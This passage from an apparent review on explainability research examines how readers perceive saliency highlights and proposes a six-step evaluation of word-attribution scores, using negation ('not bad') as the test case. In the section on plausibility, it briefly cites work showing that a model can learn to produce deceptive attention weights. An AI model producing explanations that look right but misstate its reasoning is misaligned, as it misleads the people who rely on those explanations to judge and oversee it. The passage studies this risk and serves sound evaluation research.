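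The third study also tested two remedies. One adjusted the colours to compensate for the distortions found in the first study. This removed the drift over time but produced a different distortion for word length. The other replaced the colours with bar charts above the words, so that long words no longer had larger coloured areas. The bars eliminated the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions, including the effect of rank.

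### The influence of neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of one word changes the perceived importance of the next. They used the same rating task and a similar statistical model, with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. Of the participants, 64 saw random colours and another 36 saw SHAP scores from a BART model.

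The new terms in the analysis depend on a word's colour and on the difference between its colour and its neighbour's. The analysis has separate terms for left and right neighbours, and for neighbours that do or don't form a phrase with the word. "New" and "York" form a phrase, for example, because they belong together grammatically and occur together unusually often. The table shows F values, which indicate how clearly the data show an effect, not how large it is in rating points.

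| Factor | Schuff and colleagues, first study | Jacovi and colleagues, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the rated word | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| Time in the session | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Left neighbour, separate | not tested | 1.5 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | not tested | 0.5 |
| Right neighbour, separate | not tested | 0.5 |
| Right neighbour, same phrase | not tested | 0.0 |

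The first three neighbour effects were statistically significant, but two only narrowly (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). The effect of a right neighbour in the same phrase was not significant.

The direction of the effect depended on whether the words formed a phrase. If they did, the rating moved towards the left neighbour's colour, so a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. If they didn't, a strongly coloured neighbour made the rated word seem less important, which is a contrast effect.

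With SHAP scores, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but the pattern changed. Right neighbours in the same phrase produced assimilation for weakly coloured words and contrast for moderately coloured ones. The evidence that neighbours affect ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of their effect. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist in one realistic setting, and advise against assuming they are the same elsewhere.

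Assimilation could lead people to see an effect that the scores leave out. Suppose a display gives "not" a deep colour and leaves "good" blank, as Shapley values would for both the reversing classifier and the additive one. A reader who takes "not good" as one phrase may think "good" is important too, which is correct only for the reversing classifier. In the experiment with random colours, however, assimilation occurred only for words with a moderate colour, so it might not affect a blank "good".

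Participants in both studies rated only how important a word was, not whether it changed the effect of another, so the studies don't directly measure whether readers infer interactions. Some comments suggest that people think in phrases. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, a participant rating "it" in "took care of it" remarked that the word means nothing outside the phrase, and guessed that the model was evaluating it by itself. A fluent reader who sees "not" and "good" in the same colour may assume that the model combined them, because the reader understood them together.

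### Plausibility as a goal

Plausibility is still useful for some purposes. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post may want to find the offending words quickly, regardless of what the classifier relied on. Overlap with the words that other moderators marked directly measures how well an explanation helps with this. The moderator would need different evidence to decide whether to trust the classifier on the next post.

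Training a model on the words people marked can also improve it. Mathew and colleagues found that classifiers trained this way showed less unintended bias towards the communities that hate speech targets. Such bias can make a classifier flag harmless posts because they mention one of these groups. The marks help because the model learns from them which words people consider good reasons, and the researchers could check the benefit in the model's predictions.

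Some models first select a passage and then give only that passage to the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues describe these models' explanations as faithful by construction, since the classifier never sees the other words. Training the selection to match the passages people marked therefore makes sense. But the guarantee covers only which words the classifier received, not how it combined them.

Training an explanation to look right is riskier when the model can still use the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues cite work showing that a model can easily learn to produce deceptive attention weights. Mathew and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, a wrong prediction with a reasonable-looking explanation. BERT labelled a hateful post as offensive rather than hateful, even though LIME indicated that BERT had relied on several of the words people had marked in the post.

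## What a context-sensitive evaluation has to include

An evaluation has to check both whether the model handled the text correctly and whether the scores describe the model faithfully, because readers can't judge either from how reasonable a highlight looks. This takes several tests, since each misses failures that another can detect.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Published practice |
|---|---|---|
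| 1. State the question | Different scores answer different questions | Proposed for generated text |
| 2. Check that the model responds to negation | A low score may reflect the model or the method | Common in tests of models, rare as a first step in tests of scores |
| 3. Measure what word scores miss | One number hides an interaction | Researchers report the error but still show the scores |
| 4. Use changes the model can handle | The model reacts to broken text | Two published approaches |
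| 5. Report each phenomenon separately | An average hides failures on negation | A few small studies |
| 6. Test readers' predictions | Readers misinterpret a correct score | Published for text in general, rarely for negation |

Some version of every step already exists. Our own inferences are the combination of the steps, the rule in step 3 for choosing what to display, and the use of steps 2 and 5 as requirements for word scores.

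To illustrate all six steps, suppose a language model reads the review "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" and writes "The review is positive". The output score is the log odds of "positive" against "negative", and all the numbers are illustrative. Only three words affect the score. "Thin" contributes −1 and "bad" contributes −2 by itself. "Not" contributes nothing by itself, but its interaction with "bad" adds 4. The full review therefore scores −1 − 2 + 4 = +1.

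### Step 1: State the question

When a model generates text, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a request to explain "the output" could mean several things. To remove this ambiguity, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes specifying five things, together called an Attribution Contract.

| Part of the contract | Choice for the review |
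|---|---|
| Score to explain | Log odds of "positive" against "negative" |
| What stays fixed | The instruction and the generated words "The review is" |
| Output | The next word |
| Generation process | One word at a time, from left to right |
| Features that can receive a score | The ten words of the review |

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model, as it answered 120 short questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own generated tokens got 29 per cent of the total absolute score and the question got 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone who wanted to know which words of the question mattered could wrongly conclude that the question had little influence, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

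Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and on average only 56 per cent of the top five tokens stayed the same. Explaining the logarithm of the answer's probability instead of the probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47, although both quantities always rank the possible answers identically.

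Routing inside the model can also affect the scores. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Integrated Gradients scores should sum to the change in output, but when the router chose again at every point along the path, their total differed from that change by a median of 47 per cent, even with 200 steps. Holding the router's original choices fixed reduced this gap to 17 per cent. The rankings nevertheless beat random ones in a deletion test for 91 per cent of generated tokens, so scores that don't sum to the change in output can still rank tokens usefully.

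The contract also determines how to test the scores. The experimenter should change only the words that can receive a score, keep the fixed parts as they are, and measure the output named in the contract. Letting the model write a new answer after each change would address a different question.

Writing down a contract takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't determine which contract suits a given purpose. Nguyen's figures also come from one scoring method and short answers, and the shares depend partly on how many tokens each part contains. A user with a specific concern can avoid the problem by choosing an edit, such as removing "not", and checking whether the model still writes "positive".

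### Step 2: Check that the model responds to negation

Before anyone judges an explanation's scores, minimal pairs can show whether the model responds to "not". These pairs need controls, because a model may react to any added word.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) provide such controls in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* for models that fill in a missing word. One of their examples is "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____." They kept only examples in which the model filled the gap by repeating the verb, here "smoke". They then negated either the first sentence ("doesn't like to smoke") or the second ("isn't happy to"). Either change rules out the repetition.

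One control negates both sentences, which makes the repetition natural again. Another adds "very" before "happy" instead of negating anything. The table shows the percentage of examples in which the model stopped repeating the verb. This percentage should be high in the first two rows and low in the last two.

| Change | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
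| Negate the first sentence | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Negate the second sentence | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Negate both | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| Add "very" | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

As the last row shows, "very" changed BERT large's answer almost as often as negation in the second sentence did, so the result is little evidence that the model is sensitive to negation. Only RoBERTa large came close to the expected pattern, but it still stopped repeating the verb in 43.5 per cent of the examples with two negations.

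Kletz and colleagues also checked whether the models connected the two sentences. They replaced "she" with a name, either the one in the first sentence or a different one. If the second sentence is about someone else, the dislike of smoking described in the first is irrelevant. When the first sentence was negative, RoBERTa large stopped repeating the verb in 64.1 per cent of examples with the same name and at most 10.8 per cent of those with a different one.

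Kletz and colleagues write that their test would need a complete rethink for generative models. The controls are easier to adapt than the test itself, because a generative model also assigns log odds to "positive" and "negative". For the review, the variants could be as follows:

| Clause about the acting | Output for the review |
|---|---|
| "the acting is not bad" | +1 |
| "the acting is bad" | −3 |
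| "the acting is very bad" | −4 |
| "the acting is good" | +1 |
| "the acting is not good" | −3 |
| "it is untrue that the acting is not bad" | −2 |

This model passes. "Not" raises the output before "bad" and lowers it before "good", so the model isn't treating "not" as a fixed positive or negative cue. "Very" doesn't have the same effect, and the model handles double negation correctly.

The check takes six runs and a few minutes of writing. It queries the model directly, so there is no simpler alternative. But success on one sentence may not carry over to others, as Gemma 2's conflicting results on two negation tasks showed. The evaluation can continue after a failure, but different scores will be correct.

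### Step 3: Measure what word scores miss

The Shapley values for the review are −1 for "thin", +2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". They add up to the model's output of +1, but that doesn't show how well they predict the effect of an edit. The table compares their predictions with the model's outputs and with predictions from an explanation that scores the interaction between "not" and "bad" separately (−1 for "thin", −2 for "bad", 0 for "not" and +4 for the pair).

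| Masked words | Model's output | Prediction from word scores | Prediction with the pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thin" | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "not" | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| "bad" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "not" and "bad" | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The word scores are wrong by 2 for two of the three single words, and for "bad" they also predict the wrong label. Across all maskings of the review, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.56.

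R² depends on how many words the experimenter masks, so it's better to measure the error on the edits named in step 1. We suggest showing word scores only if their predictions stay within a tolerance set in advance and never give the wrong label, and showing phrases or pairs otherwise. A score of +2 for "not bad" would be enough for someone who wants to know which clause helped the review, but someone who might edit a single word also needs the pair score.

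Testing the full text, every single word and every pair of words in a ten-word review takes 56 runs. A 300-word review would take 45,151 runs, or 600 if the experimenter tests only the pairs that include one particular "not". This shortcut misses interactions that the experimenter didn't think to look for, and even testing every pair misses the three-way interaction in "never fails to impress".

SPEX and ProxySPEX already measure the error of additive explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 showing users an estimate of the fit. We add the step of using the error to decide what users see. A simpler option is to omit the scores and show the outputs in the second column, which follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to query the model directly.

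### Step 4: Use changes the model can handle

Deleting "bad" from the review "the acting is not bad" leaves the fragment "the acting is not". Suppose the model gives the full review a score of 1, the fragment −2.5, and the natural sentence "the acting is not new" −1. The effect of "bad" would then seem to be 3.5 when the word is deleted, but 2 when it is replaced with "new". The extra 1.5 would come from the sentence being incomplete.

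One solution is to train the model on incomplete text. This is meant to meet the requirement that Madsen and colleagues call validity in their definition of faithfulness. Their other requirement, agreement, is that the scores predict the effects of interventions.

Steerling-8B meets the validity requirement for masking because it learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens. Instruction tuning also masked words in the user's messages, so the model continued to train on prompts with gaps. The mask token then serves as the neutral input for Integrated Gradients.

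Madsen and colleagues write that the path from the mask token to the real word consists of states the model was trained on. This seems true only of the path's two ends, because in training a position holds either a word or a mask, never a mixture of their embeddings.

Even if masking is a valid test, the word scores may still disagree with its effects. Training on masked text wouldn't by itself remove the Shapley values' errors in step 3. The four metrics that Madsen and colleagues track during training concern internal concepts, so good results on them don't show that the word scores match the effects of masking.

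Retraining is unsuitable for auditing a deployed model, and it can also reduce performance. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Masking alone doesn't explain that gap, because the models used for comparison were generally trained with far more computation.

The other solution leaves the model alone and keeps the altered text natural. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, a second language model acts as an editor:

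1. A scoring method ranks the words of the text.
2. The researchers mask the top 10 per cent.
3. The editor fills the gaps so that the text fits the label the classifier considered second most likely.
4. If the classifier's label stays the same, they mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to 50 per cent.

A method does well if the editor needs to change few words. The researchers trained the editor beforehand by masking 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens in labelled texts and having it restore them.

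An edited text failed the test for naturalness if the classifier gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 per cent of real sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model and leave-one-out scores, 32.8 per cent of texts with deletions failed, as did 97.3 per cent of those in which an "unknown" token replaced the top-scoring words. With the three editors, between 1.3 and 10.9 per cent failed.

A version of Gemma fine-tuned for sentiment classification rarely assigned a low probability to any of the altered texts. This doesn't prove that it handled them well, since fine-tuning can make a model worse at detecting unusual text.

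The next table shows the average percentage of words masked in film reviews with one of the editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Scoring method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 |

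SHAP and Integrated Gradients were hardly better than random. The researchers used only five steps for Integrated Gradients, which may have made its scores inaccurate.

The test is also not very sensitive to what negation does. In the example review, the editor could make the review negative by changing either "not" to "very" or "bad" to "good". A method that ranked only one of these words at the top would pass even if it didn't show how they interact. The editor could also replace a neutral word with a harsh one, so a changed label doesn't prove that the original word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier, and that generating the edits takes a lot of computation for long texts.

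For a handful of sentences, a person can write natural replacements instead. Trying several neutral words in place of "bad" reduces the risk that an unexpected effect from one of them distorts the result.

### Step 5: Report each phenomenon separately

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test sentences contain a reversal. Method A has a mean error of 2 on these and 0.2 on the rest, so its average is 0.38. Method B has an error of 0.4 on every sentence, so choosing by the average would favor Method A even though it fails on negation.

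*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a public toolkit that computes measures of faithfulness, plausibility and complexity for eight scoring methods, including a version of SHAP with interactions. One of the paper's examples is the negative review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which a classifier got wrong. The case study averages each measure over a collection of film reviews, so it can't show how the methods did on sentences like this one. The toolkit can also evaluate single sentences, so users could group the results themselves.

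Kletz and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated an earlier negation test. With BERT large, a negative first sentence reduced repetition of the verb by 21 percentage points when the second sentence began "She likes to", but by only 4 points when it began "She really does like to". An average over all wordings would not show this difference.

Separate groups of sentences could cover at least four phenomena:

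| Phenomenon | Edit to the review | What a competent model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Remove "not" | Treat the acting as a flaw |
| Intensifiers | Change "thin" to "very thin" | Lower the output further |
| Redundancy | Write "thin and flimsy", then remove one or both adjectives | Change little until both are gone |
| Long-distance relations | Put "whatever other critics may have written" between "not" and "bad", then remove "not" | Treat the acting as a flaw |

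The third column helps to evaluate the model. An explanation passes if it predicts what the model actually does, even where that is wrong.

With 100 sentences in each group, the margin of error for a success rate is about 10 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many sentences. Running them takes little computation, but someone has to write and check them, and templates may leave out unusual forms of negation. Murdoch and colleagues reported results for negated phrases separately, but evaluations rarely have separate groups for intensifiers, redundancy and distance. A user who cares about only one review can skip this step and test the relevant edits on that review.

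### Step 6: Test whether readers can predict an edit

Even correct scores can mislead people because of distortions in how they read highlights. The final test is therefore to show readers the review and its explanation, name an edit, and ask them to predict the model's new label. A reader who sees 0 for "bad" would probably expect the review to stay positive after someone replaces "bad" with a neutral word, but in the example the output falls to −1. A reader who sees −2 for "bad" and +4 for the pair could predict this.

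*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two versions of this task. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Across more than 2,100 responses, no method clearly improved both kinds of prediction for text. People gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions. An evaluation therefore has to test people's predictions, even if it also asks them whether an explanation seems good.

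Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave participants more freedom. The 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They first guessed the model's label, then edited the review to make the model less confident, and saw its new output after each edit. Most groups also saw explanations while practising but not in the test. These are the test results for BERT:

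| Explanation during practice | Labels changed, per cent | Fall in confidence, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Highlights from a linear model | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and a list of cue words | 31.6 | 23.6 |

The linear model was trained to imitate BERT's labels, and the list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The linear model's highlights combined with this list were the only explanation that clearly helped in the test. The result for the highlights alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Integrated Gradients helped while people could see it, but the benefit disappeared in the test. No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about the label, which were right only 55 to 61 per cent of the time.

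The group without explanations could also query the model, so LIME and Integrated Gradients had no measurable benefit beyond that of direct queries. But direct queries didn't teach people to predict the model's labels for new reviews either. The cue words helped, but they may not help with negation, because a general list would show "bad" as a negative word and mislead someone editing "not bad".

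The study cost about $4,000, and each session lasted 90 minutes. Researchers can reduce the cost by replacing readers with a model, as Sun and colleagues did when they compared tokens, pairs and spans.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a new question about a passage. It received each model's answer to an earlier question about the same passage, with or without an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy across 1,204 pairs of questions.

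| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words were almost useless here, while whole sentences helped, perhaps partly because a sentence contains more information. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so much of its benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. Hong and Roth do not settle how closely such results match those of human readers.

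In a test on negation, anyone who knows English can guess that removing "not" from "not bad" makes a review less favourable, and this guess will be right for every competent model. We therefore infer that the test should also include a group that sees no explanation, and some models that ignore "not" or treat it as a fixed negative cue. Readers can then succeed consistently only if the explanation shows them which kind of model they have.
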